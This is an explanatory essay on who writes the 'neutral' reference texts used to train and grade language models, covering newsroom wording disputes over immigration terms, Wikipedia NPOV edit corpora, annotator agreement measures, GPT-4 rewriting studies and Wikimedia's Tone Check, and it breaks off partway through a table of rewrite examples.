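# Who writes the neutral texts used to train language models, and whose standards of neutrality they carry

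## How a text called neutral becomes a training target

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each word that could come next, and it learns those probabilities from examples. Where bias is a concern, as in news summaries or answers to political questions, somebody often writes or selects a version that counts as unbiased, called a neutral reference text. Developers then train the model to reproduce that text, or grade the model by how close it comes. The training target is whatever output this training makes more likely. Neutral reference texts may come from encyclopedia editors, students, journalists, company staff, other language models, or annotators, who label and rewrite texts for a dataset.

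Few editors would let "illegals" stand in the sentence "The mayor promised to protect illegals who report crimes." They could replace it with "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented immigrants", and newsrooms have supported each term. Phil Corbett of The New York Times told Poynter (2012), a journalism institute's website, that "illegal immigrants" was accurate and "as neutral as we can manage under the circumstances". USA Today permitted "undocumented", according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and the Des Moines Register settled on it after talking to people in the immigration community.

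The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, eventually rejected both "undocumented" and "illegal immigrant". Minthorn, an AP editor, told Poynter (2011) that the agency avoided "undocumented" because it was trying to be neutral, and the word made a legal question sound like a matter of paperwork. The AP still used "illegal immigrant" then, but dropped it in 2013. Colford explained in *‘Illegal immigrant’ no more* that "illegal" should describe an action, never a person. The AP's replacement was "people living in the country illegally". A developer who needs one correct answer has to pick one of these three careful wordings.

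### From the text to the model

The most direct use of the chosen wording is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input, here the loaded sentence, with its reference text. Training adjusts the model so as to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(reference word, given the input and the reference words before it)

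Raza, Bamgbose and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Developing Safe and Responsible Large Language Model* to train a model on "safe" rewrites of news and social media posts. Suppose the reference contains "undocumented immigrants", and after "The mayor promised to protect" the model gives "undocumented" a probability of 0.2 and then "immigrants" 0.9. With natural logarithms, those two words add 1.61 and 0.11 to the loss. If training raises the 0.2 to 0.8, the first figure drops to 0.22. The probabilities at any one position sum to 1, so the other candidates, including "illegal", lose a combined 0.6. The formula doesn't measure neutrality, so if the developer had put "illegal immigrants" in the reference, training would have raised the probability of "illegal" instead.

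Developers can also give the disputed words extra weight in training. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) trained on Wikipedia editors' neutrality corrections. They multiplied the loss by 1.3 for each word in the editor's version that was not in the original. Such corrections leave most of a sentence unchanged, so without some adjustment a model can do well by copying the original.

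Researchers can also use a reference text to score a model's output. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures what share of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar measures for summaries, which count the words, sequences and word pairs that an output shares with "ideal" summaries by people. Counting matches can give badly wrong results when a word is loaded. Suppose the reference is "The mayor promised to protect undocumented immigrants who report crimes." The AP's version, with "people living in the country illegally", has 14 words, of which 8 match, or 57 percent. The original sentence, with "illegals", has 9 words, of which 8 match, or 89 percent. The full BLEU formula also counts longer sequences and penalizes short outputs, but the loaded sentence still scores higher.

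Pryzant and colleagues had a similar problem. Copying the biased sentence unchanged scored 91.33 out of 100 on BLEU, while their best system scored 93.94. They therefore also counted how often a system matched the editor's version exactly, a test on which copying scores zero. But exact matching counts reasonable alternatives as mistakes. Of the 50 errors they checked by hand, 42 percent were edits that differed from the editor's, and 80 percent of those still neutralized the sentence. They concluded that neither measure could replace human judgment.

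Both kinds of score remain in use. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) reports a ROUGE score of about 0.96 against neutral references for two rewriting models trained on the same Wikipedia corrections. That is weak evidence of neutrality when a typical edit leaves most of the sentence unchanged. The paper also uses a bias detector, whose readings fell by 82 to 85 percent after rewriting, but the detector was trained on another group's bias labels for news sentences. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), a tool that flags and rewrites biased passages, uses both ROUGE and grades from a language model. A similarity score affects which model a developer keeps, though it doesn't change the model itself.

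Answers to political questions run to paragraphs, and word overlap with one model answer is a poor guide there. Developers turn instead to a written standard and an automated judge, a language model that grades texts by that standard. The usual arrangement is a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

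reward = Σ (weight of criterion × score on criterion)

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied this to domains without a single checkable answer. A rubric might, for example, have two criteria: "attributes opinions to those who hold them", with weight 2, and "does not call a person illegal", with weight 1. An answer that passes both earns 3 points, and one that passes only the first earns 2. If the second criterion were replaced with a ban on "undocumented", the answer that earned 2 points might outscore the other.

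Reference texts can also help shape a grading rubric. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how staff created reference responses for a set of about 500 questions, used them to help write the rubric, and then used them to check the automated judge. Even the reference responses did not get a perfect score under the finished rubric. OpenAI's stated purpose was to "test and train" its models, but its published results use the score as a measurement, not as a reward.

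### When the annotators split

A sentence can also have more than one reference. Suppose ten annotators fill the gap in "The mayor promised to protect ___ immigrants who report crimes", and six write "undocumented" and four write "illegal". What the model learns depends on how the developer uses the ten answers.

If all ten stay in the training data, the loss on this word is

−6 log q − 4 log(1 − q)

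where q is the probability of "undocumented" and 1 − q that of "illegal", leaving other words aside. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. That happens when 6/q = 4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6, and the model gives the two terms the annotators' own shares, 0.6 and 0.4. The average loss per answer is then 0.67. Push q up to 0.9 and the average climbs to 0.98, because the four dissenting answers have become so improbable.

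Many datasets keep only one answer per item, the gold label, which is often chosen by majority vote. Here the vote keeps "undocumented" and discards the answer of the four annotators out of ten who chose "illegal". The loss becomes −log q, which keeps falling until the model gives "undocumented" a probability of 1 and "illegal" a probability of 0.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that where people legitimately disagree, the correct target is the spread of their answers, which a majority vote distorts by discarding the other votes. They trained classifiers, models that choose among fixed labels, on three datasets with many annotators per item. Keeping the full spread reduced the gap between the models' probabilities and the spread of annotators' answers by 32 percent on average, with accuracy as good or better. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026)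 prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the expected loss is the same whether the developer enters each answer's share of the votes as a fraction or feeds in individual votes drawn in those proportions.

Some evidence suggests that this carries over from classifiers to language models. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four language models on answers to large social surveys and measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. (In the six-to-four case, two draws match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 1 for a model that always gives the majority label.) Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the four models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as survey respondents' answers on the median question. With enough data, all four models came close to the human rate. With too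 little, a model can end up either more uniform or more varied than the people it learned from, so training moves a model toward the 0.6 and 0.4 split but does not guarantee that it gets there.

The minority's choice can also disappear when the model generates text. Developers may set a model to always pick its most likely word. Such a model prints "undocumented" every time, whether it gives that word a probability of 0.6 or 1, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the output. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, lists amplified biases and less varied answers among the risks of this setting. "Illegal" appears in four outputs out of ten only if the developer kept all the votes and also lets the model draw words at random according to their probabilities.

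Training on a reward can also erode the split. Skobelev and colleagues restate a standard result that, ideally, such training makes each answer's final probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If "undocumented" starts at 0.6 and the alternative at 0.4, the judge gives "undocumented" one extra point, and β is 0.5, the probability of "undocumented" rises to 0.92.

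### What an agreement score measures

Published datasets often come with a figure for how far the annotators agreed. A bare percentage is misleading, since people who label at random also agree some of the time. The usual correction for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out along with its relatives:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

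Suppose two annotators sort 100 sentences into "biased" and "neutral". Each calls half of them biased, and they agree on 80. Random labelling in those proportions would produce agreement on about 50, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60 percent of the way from chance to full agreement. If each annotator instead calls only ten sentences biased, with no overlap, they still agree on 80. But random labelling would now produce agreement on about 82, so kappa falls to −0.11.

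Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, using how often two annotators picked at random gave the same label. For the ten annotators above, who chose between two words, that is 42 pairs in 90, or 47 percent. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing answers and graded scales. By a common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, though James points out that not all researchers accept the cut-offs. These measures suit labels better than sentences. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement may not mean much when the task is to write something new, as it is with a neutral rewrite.

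A high agreement score shows that the annotators were consistent with one another, not that they were right. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers, warn that annotators can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way or sharing a flawed assumption. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on data for educational AI, makes the same point about annotators with a common bias. For example, ten copy editors who followed the AP stylebook to the letter would have unanimously accepted "illegal immigrant" in 2012 and unanimously rejected it a year or so later, after the AP changed its guidance.

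### Four meanings of "neutral"

Whether annotators are right also depends on what their instructions meant by "neutral", a word people use in at least four senses. It can mean free of loaded wording, or words that carry a judgment about what they describe, which is what the newsrooms above were arguing over. It can mean balanced, so that each side gets a comparable hearing. It can mean proportionate to the evidence, so that a well-supported view gets more room than a fringe one. And it can mean acceptable to all sides, the sense used in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), where the test of an answer is whether people who disagree about the issue both approve of it. A text can be neutral in one sense and not in another. For example, a paragraph that gives equal space to a settled finding and a fringe theory, in mild language, is balanced and free of loaded wording but not proportionate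 to the evidence.

Working definitions often combine several of these. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit in which language models judged two online encyclopedias, uses an eight-part definition that includes nonjudgmental language, not taking sides and presenting viewpoints in fair proportion. When the auditors removed the definition and reran a sample, the models gave the identical grade in 86 percent of cases, so they were evidently applying a notion of neutrality that did not come from the definition. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) instead sets a separate standard for each type of question, on the ground that neutrality has no single scale. Other papers, including *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), hold that developers can approximate political neutrality but never reach it.

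## Wikipedia editors' corrections as training pairs

Wikipedia's volunteer editors correct one another's wording under a policy called "neutral point of view", or NPOV. Researchers have collected these corrections since 2013 because each one pairs a sentence that an editor thought was biased with that editor's neutral version.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy forbids editors to state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or to present facts as somebody's opinion. Editors should prefer nonjudgmental language and show how prominent the opposing views are, which Wikipedians call giving each view due weight. *Mind Your POV* (Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein, 2018) quotes the policy's requirement that an article represent, fairly and proportionately, all the significant views that reliable sources have published. Editors are supposed to judge proportion by what those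 sources have published and not weigh the evidence for themselves.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is officially "non-negotiable", and editors cannot agree among themselves to set it aside, but what it requires of a particular sentence is much less settled. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quotes Joseph Reagle, a scholar of Wikipedia, who wrote in 2007 that neutrality there is "not understood so much as an end result, but as a process". It also cites a study of the entry on clean coal technology, in which editors rewrote 39 facts 142 times over three years. According to a 2008 estimate, 40 percent of edits go to coordination among editors, such as reaching consensus. Editors also fight over the policy itself, as *It's All Relative* (Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser, 2023) notes. A training pair needs a finished neutral sentence, but Wikipedia has no official point at which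 a sentence is finished.

### How an edit became a training pair

Pryzant and colleagues built the Wiki Neutrality Corpus from single edits, treating the sentence each edit produced as finished. They searched English Wikipedia's history from 2004 to 2019 and found 423,823 revisions whose editors had given a reason related to NPOV.

The researchers then dropped any revision that changed more than one sentence, fewer than four characters, or more than half the words. They also dropped corrections of spelling and grammar, edits made up mostly of proper nouns, changes to tables or punctuation, and edits that added a reference or a link. A program matched each old sentence to its new version by word overlap, and they discarded pairs of very unequal length. This left 181,496 pairs, at most one per revision, so about 57 percent of the revisions contributed none.

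The average sentence has 28 words, of which the editor changed four. In 55,503 pairs the editor changed or deleted a single word, and Pryzant and colleagues ran their experiments on these simpler pairs. The corpus also has 385,639 unchanged sentences that stood next to a corrected one. The researchers labelled these neutral and used them to teach a model how neutral text reads. That label is weaker evidence than a correction, because an editor who fixes one word may not have read the neighbouring sentences closely.

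The researchers sorted 500 pairs by hand to see what kinds of bias the editors had removed. The most common type, framing bias, is the use of words tied to a particular point of view. Epistemological bias makes a claim sound more or less believable than it should, often by taking its truth for granted. Demographic bias is an assumption about gender, race or a similar category.

| Type | Share | Before | After |
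|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 57.7% | gameplay is "pilfered from" another game | "based on" |
| Epistemological | 25.0% | books "revealing" a vast world conspiracy | "alleging" |
| Demographic | 11.7% | "mankind's" idea of hell | "humanity's" |
| Noise | 5.6% | Battle of "Bassorah" | Battle of "the Camel" |

Beginners, with accounts less than a month old, made 15 percent of the neutralizing edits, compared with 34 percent of edits in general. Neutralizing edits were most common in history, politics, philosophy, sports and language, and rare in meteorology and science.

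### What the filters removed

The filters make it likely that the changed words are the biased ones, but they also limit which parts of NPOV a model can learn. One sentence in the corpus originally stated that a new downtown "will bring back" something the city had lost. An editor changed this to a downtown "which its promoters hope will bring back" the same thing, and that edit passed. Suppose another editor had found that the article gave the promoters four paragraphs and the opponents none, and had added two sentences on the opponents' case with a newspaper citation. That edit would have done more for due weight than the change of wording, but the filters would have rejected it both for changing more than one sentence and for adding a reference.

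The lower limit on length also excludes some relevant edits. Changing "the leading historian of the period" to "a leading historian of the period" alters only three characters, so it would not have qualified, although the corpus includes a very similar edit, from "the deepest game in the world" to "one of the deepest games".

Pryzant and colleagues were open about this scope, defining their target as "inappropriate subjectivity" in language and describing single-word edits as probably the simplest cases. Anyone who trains a model on the corpus and describes its output as conforming to NPOV overstates what the pairs cover. Of the meanings of "neutral" set out earlier, they mostly cover freedom from loaded wording, plus some attribution of claims to the people who make them.

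Training pairs also leave out the dispute around an edit. On Wikipedia, a reader can open the talk page, where editors argue about an article, and see why one wording prevailed. A training pair contains only the two sentences, some surrounding text and metadata. None of the published filters excludes edits that were later reversed. If two editors undid each other's change and both cited NPOV, each version could enter the corpus once as the biased sentence and once as the neutral one. Ashkinaze and colleagues list the same weaknesses, noting that each pair records one editor's judgment at one moment, without the full article.

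### Four corrections up close

The change from "revealing" to "alleging" is right if nobody has established that the conspiracy exists. If the book were about a price-fixing ring whose members later confessed, "alleging" would present a fact as an opinion, which NPOV forbids. The pair doesn't contain the information a model would need to distinguish these cases. Pryzant and colleagues saw this problem and suggested adding fact-checking so that a system could detect when a presupposition is true.

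Another pair changes "Jewish forces overcome Arab militants" to "Jewish forces overcome Arab forces". Using the same noun for both sides looks fairer, but it may remove information if the Arab fighters were irregulars and the Jewish ones belonged to an organized army. A third editor might have preferred "irregulars", which keeps that information with less of the judgment in "militants". The best word depends on what historians of the battle have written, which the corpus doesn't include.

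In a third case, an article described a man's "exploitation of leased labor" from 1874 until his death in 1894, and an editor changed "exploitation" to "use". "Exploitation" carries a judgment, but if the laborers were leased convicts, as was common in the American South at that time, most historians who have studied the practice may share that judgment. "Use" would then give readers a milder picture than the sources do.

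The last correction is hard to defend. An article about a clinic offering acupuncture and herbal medicine stated that it "can treat" many types of health conditions, and the editor changed this to "treats". The editor may have thought "can treat" sounded like an advertisement, but "treats" is a stronger claim that the treatments work. When Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the original to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, it produced "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another. Training on the editor's pair would make a model more likely to write "treats".

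Most of the corrections probably make a sentence more neutral. Suresh and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen edits that mentioned point of view and agreed that 82 reduced bias. They thought the other 18 did no great harm. Their sample came from whole-article revisions, so the figure does not apply exactly to the corpus. Pryzant and colleagues asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to compare originals with editors' versions without knowing which was which. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated the editors' versions about half a point less biased, with moderate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51). A model also learns from the minority of corrections that don't make a sentence more neutral, and training gives them the same weight as the rest.

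### Who notices the bias

People asked to find the word that an editor objected to often pick a different one. Marta Recasens, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Dan Jurafsky, who built an earlier and smaller collection of NPOV edits in 2013, showed people sentences in which an editor had changed one word and asked them to identify it. According to Pryzant and colleagues, people chose the right word 37 percent of the time. When Pryzant and colleagues repeated the test on their own corpus, 3,000 crowdworkers were right 54 percent of the time. Both results are well above chance, since a random guess in a sentence of typical length would be right about 4 percent of the time.

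Pryzant and colleagues attribute the readers' low score to the difficulty of the task, which Wikipedia usually leaves to its more senior editors. That is plausible, but the test counts only the editor's choice as correct, so it can't distinguish a reader who missed the bias from one who thought a different word was more biased. Their detector scored 76 percent after training on about 50,000 editors' choices, so its score may partly reflect having learned what Wikipedia editors usually change.

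If ordinary readers don't share the editors' eye for bias, perhaps the editors who get corrected come to share it. Pavalanathan and colleagues tested this on articles from Wikipedia's list of neutrality disputes. An editor who considers an article slanted can tag it, which puts a banner at the top with the words "The neutrality of this article is disputed". The researchers counted words from ten lists associated with bias, including Wikipedia's own "words to watch", in up to 40 revisions before the tag and 40 after it. They fitted this equation to each list:

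Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the share of the article's words that appear on the list, T is the time elapsed, and X is 0 before the tag and 1 after it. β₁ is the trend before tagging, β₂ is the jump at the tag, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

The trend turned significantly downward for nine of the ten word lists. The exception was factive words, which presuppose that what follows is true. After 40 revisions, strongly subjective words had fallen by 8.7 percent and words to watch by 5.4 percent. Attributing the decline to the tag requires assuming that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. Editors presumably tag articles when the wording is at its worst, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

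The editors whose text others had corrected changed much less. The later contributions of 4,378 such editors had slightly fewer words from four of the lists and showed no significant change on the other six, including words to watch. In 1,216 cases the two editors had also posted on a talk page around the time of the correction, but this added a significant effect on only one list. So articles move toward the norm mainly because other people rewrite them. Suresh and colleagues interpret this as tolerance, with editors accepting changes they would not have made themselves, though some may have given up. In either case, a corrected sentence in the corpus shows what the corrector wanted but not whether the first author agreed.

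Word lists are also a crude measure of neutrality. "Allege" is on one of the ten lists, so the editor who changed "revealing" to "alleging" would have raised that article's count of listed words.

### Giving a language model the policy

The studies described so far concern people and models trained on their edits. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose language model could apply NPOV given only the policy's written rules. They took sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, half of them originals and half editors' corrections, and had GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium label each one biased or neutral.

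Each model worked under six conditions. The instructions gave a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's NPOV guidelines, or those guidelines plus a description of the three bias types. Each version came either without examples or with ten labelled edits on the same topic. With 300 sentences per condition, there were 5,400 attempts across all models, of which 5,358 produced a usable answer.

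The models were right 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best combination, GPT-4 with the NPOV guidelines and no examples, reached 64 percent according to the paper's summary and 63 percent in its detailed results. The choice of instructions made no statistically significant difference for any of the models, much as in the Grokipedia audit. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help either.

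The models erred in different directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 classified 83 percent of the sentences as biased, although only half were. With examples, it still classified 59 percent as biased. Mistral-Medium passed too many biased sentences as neutral, while GPT-4's errors were about evenly split. All three received the same sentences and instructions, so the difference must come from the models, which apparently already had different thresholds for how much judgment a neutral sentence may contain. A developer who used one of them as an automated judge would get a stricter or laxer standard depending on the model.

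Models did best when a sentence had an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant", but relying on such words also led to errors. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called President Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 classified "hypocrite" as an opinion stated as a fact. But the sentence attributed the word to the advertisement, as editors should do with opinions under NPOV.

Some of the labels are doubtful, as the herbal medicine example shows. If the two versions are equally neutral in 18 percent of pairs, in line with the check by Suresh and colleagues, a perfect judge would get the other 82 percent right and half of the doubtful ones, and so score 91 percent. Doubtful labels therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the models' scores and a perfect score. A larger part may come from how the question was asked, because Ashkinaze and colleagues showed the models one version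 at a time. Suresh and colleagues argue that there is no agreed threshold above which a text counts as biased, and that people agree more when they choose the more biased of two versions.

### More editing than the editors did

In a second experiment, GPT-4 received 200 sentences that editors had already corrected, so it did not have to find the bias. It rewrote each sentence in four ways, with or without first writing a critique and with or without instructions to change only what was necessary.

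On average, GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the Wikipedia editor had removed, but only 37 percent of the words it removed were ones the editor had also removed. Not counting common words such as "the", editors mostly deleted, removing 2.4 words per sentence and adding 1.4. GPT-4 removed 5.8 words per sentence and added 8.0.

Telling the model to hold back helped somewhat. In the most restrained version, 47 percent of its removals matched the editor's, compared with 29 percent in the least restrained. But the most restrained version also caught less of what the editor had removed, 67 percent compared with 89 percent.

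The editor removed "unfortunately" from a sentence that began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java". GPT-4 did too, but in one version it also changed "rarely" to "less commonly" and added "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". In another sentence, the editor deleted "noted" before the name of the photographer Mathew Brady. GPT-4, after writing its critique, also deleted the word, but it then described Brady as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is the same praise in more words. GPT-4 also removed the word "gimmick" from an article on a wrestler. The editor had kept it, and Ashkinaze and colleagues thought the model had arguably followed the policy better.

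### When readers and editors disagree

Ashkinaze and colleagues then recruited 147 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. After a short introduction to neutral language on Wikipedia, each participant compared ten pairs of rewrites, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-4's rewrite more neutral 70 percent of the time and more fluent 61 percent of the time. In a pilot that allowed ties, people rated 21 percent of the pairs as comparable and still chose GPT-4's more often among the rest.

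A developer with these results can choose between two standards of neutrality. Training on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus makes the editor's sentence the target, so GPT-4's extra changes count as errors. Using the crowdworkers' choices as a reward would encourage those changes, because the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's rewrites. The developer picks a standard by picking a training method, perhaps without noticing.

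The public's preference deserves some weight, because Wikipedia exists for its readers and a correction that most of them find less neutral than the alternative has partly failed. Editors also make mistakes, as "treats" shows. But the participants saw one sentence without the article or its sources, so they could judge only the wording. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that tidier grammar may also have swayed them, and they point out that developers had trained GPT-4 on human ratings to write text that people like. The participants' preference for its prose is therefore partly a sign that the training worked.

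The editors had the article in front of them, and other editors could challenge their changes. That is a good reason to trust their standard for Wikipedia itself, but a weaker reason to use isolated sentences from the corpus as a standard elsewhere, without the article, the sources or the chance of a challenge. The 70 percent figure does show that "neutral according to Wikipedia editors" and "neutral according to American readers" are different targets, even for a single sentence.

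### Newer models and other languages

The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) report somewhat newer scores in *TSM-BENCH*. They mainly study how to detect machine-written text. To get realistic examples, they had models neutralize sentences as a Wikipedia editor might. They compared several prompts using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. With the policy and five examples in the prompt, the model's English rewrites had a BLEU score of 0.55 against the editors' versions, up from 0.34 with a bare instruction. GPT-4 had scored between 0.23 and 0.64 in the earlier study, depending on the instructions.

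The two studies used different samples, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign of a large change. They suggest that examples can bring a model's rewriting closer to the editors' wording, even though examples had barely improved its ability to spot bias. A separate classifier labeled 91 percent of the English rewrites neutral in style. GPT-4o mini is much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may follow the editors much more closely.

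The sentences came from the extension of the corpus to Portuguese and Vietnamese that Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) introduced in *WETBench*. They followed the original method where they could, but Vietnamese Wikipedia had so few revisions citing NPOV that they relaxed some filters to get enough pairs. They also collected paragraphs in which at least three neighboring sentences each had an NPOV edit, but found enough only in English. Paragraphs could in principle show how editors balance one view against another, which single sentences can't.

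The extension was meant to test detectors, so it does not show whether Portuguese or Vietnamese editors draw the line between biased and neutral where English-speaking editors do. It does show that the raw material is spread unevenly across languages. Whatever its readers need, a language has few neutral reference texts if its editors seldom cite NPOV.

### Wikipedia's own tone checker

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has also used editors' judgments to build a model. Its Tone Check detects promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language as someone writes and prompts them to reconsider. The reason, according to Wikipedia's Tone Check page, is that 56 percent of the new-content edits that newer volunteers made to English Wikipedia contained "peacock words", Wikipedia's name for puffery, and editors were 46.7 percent more likely to revert such edits.

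In *Detecting Peacock behavior with LLMs*, the Wikimedia Foundation describes a first test in 2024, for which its staff gathered 9,276 articles that editors had marked with warning templates. The largest groups were 4,062 articles tagged as advertising and 2,587 tagged for peacock language. The staff wanted a model that would be right in at least 70 percent of its warnings and catch at least half of the real cases. The better of two general-purpose language models was right in 54 percent of its warnings and caught 24 percent of the cases. BERT, a smaller model trained on the tagged articles, was right in 72 percent of its warnings and caught 40 percent of the cases.

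The Foundation went ahead with the smaller type of model. According to its project log, *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal* (2025), the training pairs came from templates. For evaluation, staff found bad examples by searching editors' comments on their edits for NPOV terms, and took acceptable ones from experienced users' edits to the same articles. Experienced editors therefore identify the bad examples and write the good ones. The Foundation's test plan, *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025), describes non-neutral language as what experienced volunteers would agree is non-neutral.

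Unlike the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, Tone Check uses these judgments only as labels. Its model returns a yes or no with a probability, and the writer has to reword the text.

Languages other than English have also been a difficulty. Wikimedia Foundation staff looked for peacock guidelines or templates in 19 other large Wikipedias and found none in nine of them (*Verify cost of gathering peacock training/evaluation data for top 20 languages*, 2025). A Czech volunteer explained that peacock words came under NPOV there, and a Romanian volunteer said that editors used the labels for puffery and vagueness more or less interchangeably. Tone Check nevertheless supports 17 languages, according to the Foundation's *AI/ML Request*. Five of them, including Czech, German and Italian, are among the nine. The candidate models that staff compared before building the tool were trained on at most ten languages,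 which did not include Czech or Italian. Unless later training added them, the tool judges Czech and Italian text by standards that editors of other Wikipedias set.

The Foundation asks local editors to check the results. Its plan for ten further languages, *Q1 FY2025-26 Goal* (2025), called for at least three volunteers per language, each reviewing 30 or more edits and recording whether they agreed with the model. In the first batches, some Hebrew samples contained only added references and many Arabic samples contained only category labels, so reviewers had no tone to judge in them.

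In July 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation opened a related feature, Revise Tone, to everyone on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias. It shows newcomers passages in existing articles that may need a more neutral tone. The Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* (2026) reports that newcomers in the trial completed 38.7 percent more of these tasks than of the usual copyediting ones, with no decline in the quality of their edits. If researchers later collect those revisions as examples of neutral writing, part of the new corpus will consist of beginners' responses to a model's suggestions, whereas the old corpus consisted mostly of corrections that experienced editors chose to make.

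The Wikimedia Foundation lets each Wikipedia's community exclude whole types of page from Tone Check, and gives biographies, political ideologies and active conflicts as examples.

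## "Safe versions" written by university volunteers and GPT-4

Wikipedia's editors were improving articles, and researchers later turned their corrections into training data. Shaina Raza and colleagues at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, produce unbiased texts specifically to train models. They collect biased or offensive texts and create a version of each that they call "safe" or "benign". Volunteers wrote the safe versions for one of their datasets, and GPT-4 drafted them for two others. In 2026 the institute released a tool that rewrites any English text a user pastes in.

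### From volunteers to GPT-4

Raza and colleagues built the Content Moderation Dataset from 20,000 English texts of roughly 100 to 500 words, sampled from about 3.7 million news and social media records. The twenty volunteer annotators were five experts from fields such as psychology, statistics and computer science, and fifteen students, with each expert mentoring three. They labelled every text for bias, toxicity, sentiment and harm, and rewrote the ones they considered unsafe. They chose the gold labels, including the safe version, by majority vote, and experts stepped in if a dispute remained. Because the experts mentored the students, the votes were probably less independent than those of twenty strangers.

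For *MBIAS*, Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024) had GPT-4 write the safe versions of a smaller set of 8,500 texts. Volunteers then compared each draft with the original and corrected any problems they saw. (The paper counts 12 volunteers but describes three experts with four students each, which would make 15.) This saves a lot of time, but it also means that the wording is GPT-4's unless a volunteer objects, and people who check a fluent draft tend to accept wording they would not have written themselves.

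GPT-4 had an even larger role in the dataset that *BEADS* (Raza, Rahman and Zhang, 2024) describes. The dataset has about 50,000 texts, 8,300 with safe versions. GPT-4 produced provisional labels and rewrites and scored its own confidence in them. Twelve reviewers reassessed the low-confidence answers, met to settle disagreements and redid the annotation where they thought it necessary. They were therefore less likely to check a rewrite that GPT-4 got wrong with high confidence.

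Both papers justify using GPT-4 by citing studies in which language models annotated text at least as well as people. Those studies mostly concern labelling, though, and a label is easier to check than a rewrite. Raza and colleagues warn that automated annotation without human oversight often introduces new biases, which is why they kept the reviewers.

### Instructions to be positive

Each training example in the Content Moderation Dataset includes an instruction to keep a post's original intent and facts while presenting the content in a "benign, unbiased, and positive manner". In one example, someone who has just seen a new film calls it terrible and a waste of time. The model answer thanks the writer for the feedback, acknowledges that opinions about films can differ, and offers to recommend others. A customer service agent might reply this way, but the answer fails as a rewrite because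 it omits the writer's only point, that the film is bad.

Raza and colleagues define unsafe texts as those that are biased, toxic, harmful or stereotyping, or that "convey negative sentiments", so a complaint can need correcting just because it is negative. But none of the four meanings of "neutral" set out earlier requires a positive tone, and a neutral report can contain bad news, such as a failed harvest.

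GPT-4 received somewhat different instructions for MBIAS. It had to remove every form of bias, toxicity, stereotyping and harm, keep the essence of the message, and make sure that the result "promotes inclusivity and neutrality". Inclusivity and neutrality conflict whenever the original writer is arguing against inclusion, because promoting inclusivity then means taking the other side. The examples in the prompt favour inclusivity. One begins with "Men are naturally better leaders than women" and gives "Leadership skills are not determined by gender" as the correct response, followed by the assurance that anyone can be a great leader.

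### What the rewrites change

The table sorts seven published pairs by how much the rewrite differs from the original. The patient's record comes from the Vector Institute's announcement of its rewriting tool (2026). The pairs on millennials and on women in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) come from the Content Moderation Dataset, and the other four come from MBIAS. Originals without quotation marks are paraphrased.

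| Original | Replacement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "noncompliant patient refused medication" | "patient declined medication" | Tone |
| "Technology is ruining our lives by making us less social." | "Technology can impact social interactions, with both isolating and connecting effects." | Claim weakened |
| "Millennials are too sensitive and don't understand real work." | "There is a perception that millennials have different work ethics." | Claim weakened |
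| "Migrants tend to send most of their earnings back home." | "Migrants contribute to economic diversity." | Different claim |
| Younger staff adapt better than older staff and pick up new technology faster. | "All employees bring valuable skills and insights to technology." | Different claim |
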